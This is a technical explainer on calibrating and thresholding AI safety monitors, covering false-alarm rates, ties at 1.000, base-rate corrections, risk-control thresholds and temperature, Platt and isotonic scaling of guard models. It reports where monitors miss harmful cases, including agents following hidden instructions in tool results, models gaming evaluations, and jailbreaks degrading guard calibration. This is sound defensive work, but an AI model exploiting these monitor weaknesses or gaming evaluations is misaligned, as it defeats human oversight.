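Some monitors score an agent's session after every action and raise an alarm if any score crosses the threshold. If each check of a harmless session has a false-positive rate of p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 20, that is 18%. Errors within a session are probably correlated, so the chance could be lower. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without independence the chance can be anywhere between p and np, so an operator has to measure false alarms per session.

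### What a good average ranking can hide

Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the thresholds that matter when harmful cases are rare. Monitor C scores 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts above every harmless one, but its scores for the other 20 are distributed like those of harmless transcripts. Monitor D scores 80% of the harmless transcripts below every harmful one, but its scores for the remaining 20% are distributed like those of harmful transcripts. Both have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

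At a false-positive rate of 1%, C catches 80 harmful transcripts and D catches five. D cannot distinguish the harmful transcripts from some of the harmless ones. The 999 false alarms allowed at this rate are a twentieth of those harmless transcripts, so D catches only a twentieth of the harmful ones.

Gao found a gap of this kind in monitors trained on the internal states of an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent read tool results containing hidden instructions, and the monitors had to predict whether it would follow them. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 harmful cases. Part of the contrast arises because the AUROC was calculated over individual runs, while each case groups up to ten runs of the same task. A similar monitor, with both figures measured per case, had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught two of the 38.

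### AUROC on a logarithmic axis

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use a measure that concentrates on low false-positive rates. They plot the detection rate against the logarithm of the false-positive rate, from 0.001 to 0.1, and take the area under that part of the curve. Divided by the width of the range, the area is an average detection rate:

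log-space AUROC = (1 / log 100) × integral from 0.001 to 0.1 of (detection rate at f) / f df

False-positive rates between 0.001 and 0.01 take up less than 1% of the horizontal axis in an ordinary AUROC, but half of the axis in this measure. Monitor C scores about 0.80 on it and monitor D about 0.11. Cunningham and colleagues prefer this measure to the detection rate at a single false-positive rate, which they found too noisy.

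The choice of measure can change which monitor looks better. In one of Gao's experiments, training a monitor to rank well only at false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, the monitor caught more cases (81% instead of 78%) and had a lower false-positive rate (6.7% instead of 8.7%). When the training concentrated on rates up to 5%, detection fell from 72% to 57%, so the experiment is better evidence that the choice of measure matters than that this training method works.

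### When many scores read 1.000

Rounding can turn the extreme scores of tuned models into ties. Suppose that 2% of the harmless transcripts and 90 of the 100 harmful ones all score 1.000. The operator can flag every transcript at 1.000, which adds 1,998 false alarms, or flag none of them and miss all 90 harmful ones. No threshold catches these 90 with a false-positive rate below 2%. Flagging a random half of the tied transcripts would halve both the false alarms and the detections. AUROC barely reflects the problem. It is still 0.94 if the monitor ranks the other ten harmful transcripts at random among the remaining harmless ones.

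Rounding to three decimals turns every score above 0.9995 into 1.000, so log-odds of 8, 12 and 20 all look the same. Number formats can also cause this rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, and any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. In the usual 32-bit format, probabilities round to 1 only above log-odds of about 17. Both formats are much more precise near zero, so P("no") can still be distinguished from 0 when P("yes") has rounded to 1.

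Storing the log-odds, log P("yes") − log P("no"), avoids most of this loss. In a sample response from OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, three tokens of a greeting have probabilities of 0.99995, 0.999996 and 0.999995, which all round to 1.000. Their log-probabilities exceed those of the second most likely tokens by 10.95, 13.60 and 12.81, so the tokens can still be ranked by log-odds.

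The extra digits help only if harmful transcripts tend to have larger log-odds than harmless ones within the tied group. If tuning has pushed both equally far, the log-odds break the ties at random. Log-odds also have limited precision, because bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125.

Incomplete lists of tokens cause a similar problem. OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and sometimes fewer than the developer requested. When "yes" is nearly certain, other spellings of "yes" and other ways to begin a sentence may push "no" off the list. Code that treats a missing token as having zero probability then gives a score of exactly 1. A safer method uses the probability of the last token on the list as an upper limit for "no", which gives a lower bound on the log-odds. The interface also returns −9999 in place of the log-probability of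 some very unlikely tokens, and software should not treat that number as a measurement.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and a score calibrated on such a set is far too high for ordinary traffic. By Bayes' rule, for any score s,

odds of harm given s = (harmful share / harmless share) × LR(s)

Here LR(s), the likelihood ratio, is the frequency of score s among harmful cases divided by its frequency among harmless ones. On balanced data, half the cases are harmful, so a calibrated score of 0.9 means LR = 0.9/0.1 = 9. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, the odds of harm at that score become 9 × 1/999 = 0.009, a probability of about 0.9%.

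On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same number to every score. With r for the harmful share,

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(r_new/(1 − r_new)) − log(r_old/(1 − r_old))

In this example the correction subtracts log 999, or about 6.9, from the log-odds. The ranking of cases doesn't change, but a balanced score has to reach 0.999 before harm is as likely as not. Rounding therefore matters more, because a score shown as 1.000 could mean anything from a 67% probability of harm to near certainty.

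The correction assumes that only the share of harmful cases has changed, while harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. Test sets often break this assumption by including difficult harmless cases. Cunningham and colleagues used many harmless prompts that look harmful, and they expected far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. High scores would then be rarer among real harmless cases than among those in the test set, and the corrected probabilities would be too low.

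### Which uses need probabilities

A team that can review 200 transcripts a day needs only a ranking, because it can read the 200 with the highest scores. A ranking is also enough to control false alarms when harm is very rare. Unless many transcripts share the threshold score, flagging the top 1% of recent traffic gives a false-positive rate of about 1% or less, even if tuning has badly distorted the scores. This method needs no labels, but an operator who recomputes the threshold every day will get the same number of alarms during a wave of attacks as on a quiet day.

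An operator needs a probability to decide whether a review is worth its cost. If a review costs $5 and catching a harmful transcript prevents $1,000 of damage on average, reviews pay for themselves when the probability of harm is above 0.5%. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, that probability corresponds to a balanced score of about 0.83. An operator who mistook balanced scores for probabilities would review every transcript that scored above 0.005.

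The size of the scores also matters when monitors are combined. Suppose two monitors with independent errors each give a transcript a balanced score of 0.9. Each score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, so the combined ratio is 81, and with one harmful case in 1,000 the probability of harm is 81/(81 + 999), or 7.5%. If tuning has multiplied the second monitor's log-odds by five, its likelihood ratio appears to be 59,049 instead of 9, and the combined probability is 99.8%. A small classifier fitted to labelled cases can learn to give the second monitor less weight. It can also adjust for correlated errors, which are likely if both monitors are prompts to the same model.

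Applying an existing threshold to new data is the most demanding use of the scores. A threshold of "0.5% probability of harm" keeps its meaning only if the scores are also calibrated on the new data. Even trained guard models vary in calibration depending on which system wrote the replies.

### Thresholds set by risk control

Operators with labelled harmless cases can limit false alarms without calibrating the scores at all. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for monitors that score a conversation or a solution repeatedly as a model writes it. They count how many labelled harmless cases would raise an alarm at each possible threshold. If k out of n would, a threshold is acceptable for a limit of ε when

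(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The operator picks the acceptable threshold that flags the most cases. If the limit is 1%, an acceptable threshold can raise up to nine false alarms on 999 harmless cases. With fewer than 99 harmless cases, no threshold that flags anything is acceptable.

This rule keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give too low a threshold. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The simplest way to do that is to set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, and to flag only scores above it. A threshold with a true false-positive rate above α would have a chance of less than (1 − α)^m of producing no false alarms among m cases. As Gao shows, 95% confidence therefore requires

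m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

A 5% limit requires 59 harmless cases, a 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The cases must be independent, so ten runs of the same task don't count as ten cases.

Risk control limits false alarms, but it can't make the scores informative. For the monitor whose scores tied at 1.000, a 1% limit would put the threshold at 1.000, and the monitor would flag nothing. Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model, using the probability that Llama Guard, a trained guard model, assigned to "safe". False alarms stayed within the limits, but the monitor caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. A monitor trained for another dataset caught nearly all of the harmful conversations in that dataset.

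They also tried to detect wrong math solutions from the lowest token probability in each step. With false alarms limited to 30%, this caught about half of the wrong solutions, while a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90%. The token probabilities came from the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is only indirect evidence about a monitor's verdict.

Small calibration sets require cautious alarm thresholds, which make monitors miss more targets. One of Gao's monitors, which looked for high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957. With only 69 harmless calibration cases, keeping its false-positive rate within a 5% limit required a threshold so cautious that the actual rate was 0.7%, and the monitor caught 64% of the targets.

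The failure in Gao's agent experiment is more serious because the false-alarm rate exceeded its limit. With a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 19%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets covered different tasks in the same software, and an operator's traffic can easily change more than that. An overall limit also allows large differences between kinds of work. A text-based monitor in the same experiment had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall, but 14% on tasks in a Slack workspace.

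### Missed cases and false alarms in 22 monitors

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, measured how general models behave as monitors when nobody adjusts a threshold. They prompted 22 models to judge 1,505 pairs of responses, where each pair answers the same request once with misbehavior and once without. The misbehavior includes writing insecure code, letting a hint in the prompt sway the answer, and gaming an evaluation instead of doing the task.

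The models' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Part of this pattern may come from differences in the models' thresholds rather than in how well they distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. A yes/no verdict applies a threshold that the operator didn't choose. Yang and colleagues collected no graded scores, so their results can't show whether a model with many misses would do well at a lower threshold.

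The prompt also affected how readily a model raised an alarm. When the researchers required a model to quote evidence for any misbehavior it reported, it missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. But for answers swayed by hints, miss rates stayed high and false alarm rates stayed low with either prompt.

Training helped mainly on the kind of misbehavior in the training data. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on insecure code, its miss rate on similar cases fell from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%. On coding tasks that involved gaming the evaluation, its miss rate rose to 86%. Even a 3% false-positive rate would produce 2,997 false alarms in the example of 100,000 transcripts, along with at most 100 correct ones. Real traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses are to prompts designed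 to induce misbehavior.

### Replacing the underlying model

A threshold applies only to the combination of model and prompt it was set for. If a new version of the model ranks transcripts in the same order but doubles all the log-odds, a threshold of 0.95 also flags every transcript that used to score between 0.81 and 0.95. Resetting the threshold fixes this, but it doesn't help if the new version ranks transcripts differently or if many scores rise to 1.000 and tie.

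The blog post *Alignment is not free: How model upgrades can silence your confidence signals* (2025) describes how a content-moderation company lost a useful confidence signal when it upgraded its model. In an online discussion of the post, its writer cited the GPT-4 calibration results as a possible explanation, but called this "more of a hunch" and wondered whether anyone could reproduce the effect. An upgrade changes many things besides preference tuning, so this one company's anecdote is weak evidence about the cause, but it is a good reason to test a new model before switching.

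Operators who rent a model can't avoid replacing it for long. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its first listed version. Before switching, an operator can score the same recent transcripts with both models, compare the rankings, and count the ties among the highest scores. This doesn't require labels, but the operator needs labelled cases to tell whether a changed ranking is better or worse.

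### Which commercial models return token probabilities

A replacement may not return token probabilities at all. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only when reasoning is switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither can supply a token-probability score. It can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the sample greeting came from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off.

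Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* also reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but gave an error when a request asked for two or more alternatives. A monitor needs the probabilities of both "yes" and "no" to compute its score.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to Claude models that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and leaves that part of the response empty, without an error message. Software written for another provider could therefore run normally but receive no scores.

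Google's support for token probabilities has changed over time. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's platform. J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models didn't return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer wrote that the feature had worked until that day and quoted an error message saying that the model didn't support it. Someone replied that it had also stopped working on Gemini 2.5.

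| Models | Token probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI's documentation |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | Anthropic's documentation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Developers' reports |
| Gemini 2.5 | Reports conflict | Developers' reports |

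Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers can read every logit, and they avoid the 20-token limit and forced upgrades. Those who need one of the other models can sample several verdicts or ask the model to state a score. Sampling works poorly when harm is rare because it gives few distinct scores. With 20 verdicts per transcript, operators can't achieve a false-positive rate of 0.1% if more than one harmless transcript in 1,000 gets "yes" all 20 times.

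## Temperature scaling and other corrections to the scores

An operator with labelled cases can correct a monitor's scores without changing the model. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant T:

corrected log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) / T

With T = 2.5, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.86, and 0.90 becomes about 0.71. A score of 0.5 stays the same because its log-odds are zero. A T below 1 makes scores more extreme.

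### Fitting the temperature

The operator runs the monitor on transcripts with known labels, records the log-odds, and finds the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss. The monitor then divides the log-odds of every new transcript by that T. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized the method by showing that this single constant worked surprisingly well on most of the image and text classifiers tested.

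For example, suppose a monitor gives 0.99 to 50 labelled transcripts, of which 40 are harmful, and 0.01 to another 50, of which 10 are harmful. It is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 99%. The log loss is lowest when the corrected scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so

T = log(0.99/0.01) / log(0.8/0.2) = 4.595 / 1.386 ≈ 3.3

The average loss falls from 0.93 to 0.50. But with only a hundred labels, the monitor's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, which corresponds to a T from 4.8 down to 2.3.

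Real scores take many values, so the operator has to search for T numerically. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, which makes the search easy. It also shows that log-probabilities give exactly the same result as raw logits, so operators who rent a model need only the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The fit fails if the monitor makes no mistakes on the labelled cases. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the corrected scores all go to 0 or 1. With a small labelled set, a perfect record may just be luck, and the correction would make an overconfident monitor even more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T fall below 1, or smoothing the labels slightly.

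### Why a single score keeps its ranking

Temperature scaling converts each score to log-odds, divides it by a positive T and converts it back. These steps are all strictly increasing and the same for every transcript, so they preserve the order of the scores, including any ties. AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change.

Temperature scaling can correct a monitor's probabilities but not its ranking. It also can't separate scores already rounded to 1.000.

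*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with saved "yes" and "no" logits from two models that judged whether one variable directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-31B, which was overconfident. They made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which was already better calibrated. AUROC stayed nearly the same for both models.

### When the order can change

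The proof covers one score per transcript. Many monitors average several scores, for example from different prompts or from chunks of a long transcript, and rescaling before the averaging can change the order:

| | Scores | Average | Scores at T = 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript A | 0.99, 0.40 | 0.695 | 0.863, 0.459 | 0.661 |
| Transcript B | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.584, 0.584 | 0.584 |

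Rescaling moves A above B in the ranking. Near 1, large differences in log-odds produce only small differences in probability, so A's extreme score raises its plain average only slightly. Softening the scores before averaging them increases that score's influence. AUROC could rise or fall, depending on whether one very suspicious chunk is better evidence of harm than two moderately suspicious ones.

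Rescaling after averaging the chunk scores can't change the order of the transcripts. Rescaling before averaging can't change it either if the monitor averages log-odds, or if it takes the highest chunk score instead of an average. If a monitor adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes", dividing each token's logit by T before adding can also reorder transcripts, so it is safer to compute the final log-odds first and then divide by T. Fitting a separate T for each kind of transcript can change the overall order, but not the order within each kind.

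### Adding an offset

Because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, it can't correct a monitor whose scores are too high overall. Suppose 30% of the transcripts scored 0.9 are harmful, and 5% of those scored 0.6 are. The best temperature is then infinite, which turns every score into 0.5.

Platt scaling adds an offset:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

The operator fits a and b by minimizing the same log loss. In this example, a = 1.17 and b = −3.42 give exactly 0.30 and 0.05. Temperature scaling is the special case where b = 0 and a = 1/T. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking as long as a is positive. Correcting for a different base rate changes only the offset b and keeps a = 1.

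*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows how much the offset can matter. It corrected the confidence that small tuned models stated in their own answers, fitting each correction method on half of the cases and testing it on the other half.

| Model and questions | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
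| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Temperature scaling left large errors on the three trivia tests, probably because the models were wrong most of the time. If a model is right 20% of the time and its confidence stays above 50% at every temperature, its ECE can't fall below 0.30. Most transcripts that a monitor reads are harmless, so temperature scaling can easily leave large errors in its scores too.

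A low ECE after Platt scaling can be misleading. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared corrections on nine datasets. Platt scaling often cut the calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but it tended to do so by moving all the scores close to the base rate, and the Brier scores remained high. The original scores probably contained little information. A fitted slope close to zero is a sign of this problem, so operators should check the slope as well as the corrected ECE.

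### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, without assuming a straight line on the log-odds scale. Suppose six transcripts, in order of increasing score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their average label. The corrected scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

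Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it creates ties, which can slightly raise or lower AUROC. More seriously, the top step now assigns a probability of 1 to harm based on two transcripts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that isotonic regression can correct complicated distortions that Platt scaling can't, but needs more labelled data to avoid overfitting.

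Scores with few distinct values make the overfitting worse. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared corrections for scores that combined the verdicts of several model judges. Isotonic regression memorized the labelled cases, and temperature scaling couldn't correct errors that were larger in one direction than the other. Platt scaling was the most robust default, so an operator with a few hundred labels should probably start with it.

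*ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that none of these corrections guarantees a false-positive rate. An operator who needs a limit on false alarms should therefore still set the threshold by risk control.

### Repairing an early RLHF model

The best-known evidence that a single temperature can undo the effects of preference tuning on calibration comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The paper tested a model tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and the model looked badly miscalibrated on all three evaluations plotted. A temperature of T = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on all three.

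The same T worked each time, which matters because a temperature that transfers between tasks doesn't require new labels for each one. The researchers also cite an earlier finding that RLHF models had about as much gender bias as the plain language model run at a lower temperature, which also suggests that the training had mostly sharpened the original probabilities.

The earlier example of a reward for correct verdicts shows why temperature scaling can work. The reward turned true probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 into scores of 0.80, 0.945 and 0.998. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 3 turns these scores back into about 0.61, 0.72 and 0.89, because the reward had multiplied all three log-odds by roughly three. If a reward for caution affected only some transcripts, no single temperature could remove all the resulting errors.

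The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. The model dates from 2022, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

A newer result suggests that DPO, at least, can cause repairable damage. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three published checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, before and after fitting a temperature without using labels.

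| Training | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| + DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| + reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO raised the ECE by 10 points, and the last stage added almost nothing. After rescaling, the three Brier scores are practically identical, so DPO seems to have only slightly reduced the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The evidence comes from one family of models answering exam questions, but it supports the view that DPO mainly distorted the scale of the scores.

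### Temperatures for zero-shot monitors

Hu tested temperature scaling on six general chat models that acted as zero-shot content moderators. For each model, Hu fit one temperature, T, on half of the pooled test items and measured the result on the other half, over 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
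| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 40% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 85% | 8% |

Before correction, all six models had a higher log loss than a constant score of 0.5, which would have had a loss of 0.693. This was true even of Qwen2.5-32B, which gave the right verdict 86% of the time, because the models made confident mistakes. Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and most of the fitted temperatures were well above the 2.5 that corrected the 2022 model.

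The last two columns are the same before and after scaling, because scaling moves no score across 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B still flags nearly everything, so only about 52% of what it flags on this balanced test is harmful. Its ECE after scaling, 0.118, is the largest of the six. Platt scaling, which adds an offset, might help, but Hu didn't test it. Changing the prompt did help. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones worded to sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%.

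These are favorable conditions for temperature scaling, because the fitting and test items came from the same seven benchmarks in the same proportions. The ECE figures also measure the calibration of answer confidence, so they can hide errors in the harm score that cancel each other out.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the labelled cases and the new cases differ. They measured nine guard models, some of which judge users' prompts and some only the replies. The results show how well the corrections work on safety scores, but they aren't clean evidence about preference tuning, because developers train guards on labelled safety data and the study didn't compare any guard with the model it was built from.

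The guards were poorly calibrated even on ordinary benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). Calibration also varied widely between benchmarks. The first Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that Qwen3Guard, a newer guard, classifies very well but still makes many mistakes with more than 90% confidence.

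Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, made calibration much worse. On a set of jailbreaks, the six guards that judge both prompts and replies had an average ECE of 51% for the prompts and 20% for the replies. WildGuard had an ECE of 35% on the prompts even though it classified them well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of detections and false alarms) of 93%.

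Calibration also depended on which system had written the replies:

| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0% (Qwen) | 30.1% (Solar) |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |

Part of this variation is noise, because each system contributed only 33 to 69 replies, which the researchers sorted into 15 bins. But some of it must be real. Most guards had an ECE of zero on replies from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because those models clearly refused the harmful requests. A monitor's calibration may therefore change when the company replaces the monitored agent, even if the monitor stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a similar problem with reward models, where a fitted correction becomes less accurate as the model in training changes.

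### Three corrections to the guards

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest and applied it to all the other benchmarks. They also tried two corrections that need no labels.

Contextual calibration runs the guard on a blank input and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias. For every other input, it divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the blank input, then renormalizes. This is equivalent to subtracting the blank input's log-odds from the log-odds of every other input. Batch calibration replaces the blank-input probabilities with each label's average probability over a batch of unlabelled cases.

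| Guard | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | | |
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| **Replies** | | | | |
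| Llama-Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

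Temperature scaling lowered 12 of the 15 average ECEs, but never by more than 3.3 percentage points. It made no difference to Llama-Guard3 on prompts and raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%. The paper's appendix lists MD-Judge among the guards that were not overconfident, so temperature scaling probably raised its ECE by softening its scores until they were underconfident.

The source of the labels explains some of the disappointing results. Fitting T on just 100 labelled cases from the same collection as one of the test sets lowered Llama-Guard's ECE on that set's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 26.0%. On the replies in that collection, Llama-Guard3's ECE was 11.1% without scaling, 13.0% with the XSTest temperature, and 8.6% with the temperature fitted on the same collection.

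The remaining ECE of 19.9% is still high. Llama-Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in this set and flagged only 2% of the harmless ones, and a temperature can't correct such a one-sided error. By contrast, in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, one temperature cut the ECE of a better-calibrated guard from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards on prompts but only two of the nine on replies. It treats a guard's score on a blank input as bias, but a blank input really is harmless, so a guard that rates it safe may not be biased. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method added 5.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt, and the average ECE rose by almost 10 points. The correction makes more sense for Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which gave a blank reply only a 29% chance of being safe. Removing that bias lowered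 the ECE on replies from 26.1% to 19.0%.

Batch calibration raised the average ECE of all six guards on prompts. It pushes the average score towards 0.5, which is wrong for any batch that isn't evenly split between harmful and harmless prompts. On the two prompt sets that contain only harmful prompts, Llama-Guard3's ECE rose from about 8% to 24%. Ordinary traffic is mostly harmless. If a monitor's average harm score is 0.01, batch calibration would add 4.6 to the log-odds of every score and turn a score of 0.05 into 0.84.

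These methods can't correct some of the guards' errors. Liu and colleagues had Llama-Guard3 classify blank replies to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. The average probability of "safe" was 63% after the safe prompts and 16% after the unsafe ones, so the guard was partly classifying the request instead of the reply. This error shifts the scores of some transcripts more than others, so applying the same function to every score can't remove it.

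### Using the base model instead of labels

Labelled harmful transcripts are scarce, but a base model is often available. Luo and colleagues fit T so that the tuned model's probabilities match those of its base model on unlabelled cases. If the tuned model gives a transcript 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.80, the matching temperature is the ratio of their log-odds, 4.595/1.386, or about 3.3. The method relies on the base model being well calibrated.

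Luo and colleagues fit the temperature only on cases where both models give the same answer, because disagreements would distort it. Suppose the tuned model gives 0.99 and the base model gives 0.30. Raising the temperature brings the tuned score closer to 0.30 but never below 0.5, so the best temperature for this case is infinite. Every disagreement on a yes/no question pushes the fitted temperature up in this way. The base model's 0.30 is also a poor guide to how often the tuned model's "yes" is right, particularly if tuning has made the model more accurate.

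On MMLU exam questions, this did about as well as temperature scaling with labels:

| Tuned model | ECE, uncorrected | Agreement method, no labels | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the labelled version fitted a separate temperature for each of 57 subjects with few labels per subject. Still, the method worked with unrelated base models. Using any one of three small open models reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21% to between 7% and 8%. The method also reduced Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 31% to 5% on yes/no questions about whether the model's own answer was correct, which is the format closest to a monitor's.

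Luo and colleagues also report that the corrected models were more accurate on answers above any fixed confidence threshold. This is mostly because the correction lowers the confidence scores, so fewer answers are above the threshold. Raising the threshold on the original scores would have had much the same effect.

For monitors, the weak point of this method is its assumption that the base model is well calibrated. Azmat and colleagues found that the base Llama 3 8B ranked harmful replies barely better than chance on one benchmark, and Cruz and colleagues found that base models gave most people scores close to 0.5 regardless of their details. A tuned monitor that copied the confidence of such a model would become underconfident. An operator should first check the base model on a few labelled transcripts, and could then use the same labels to fit T directly.

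### Building the temperature into training

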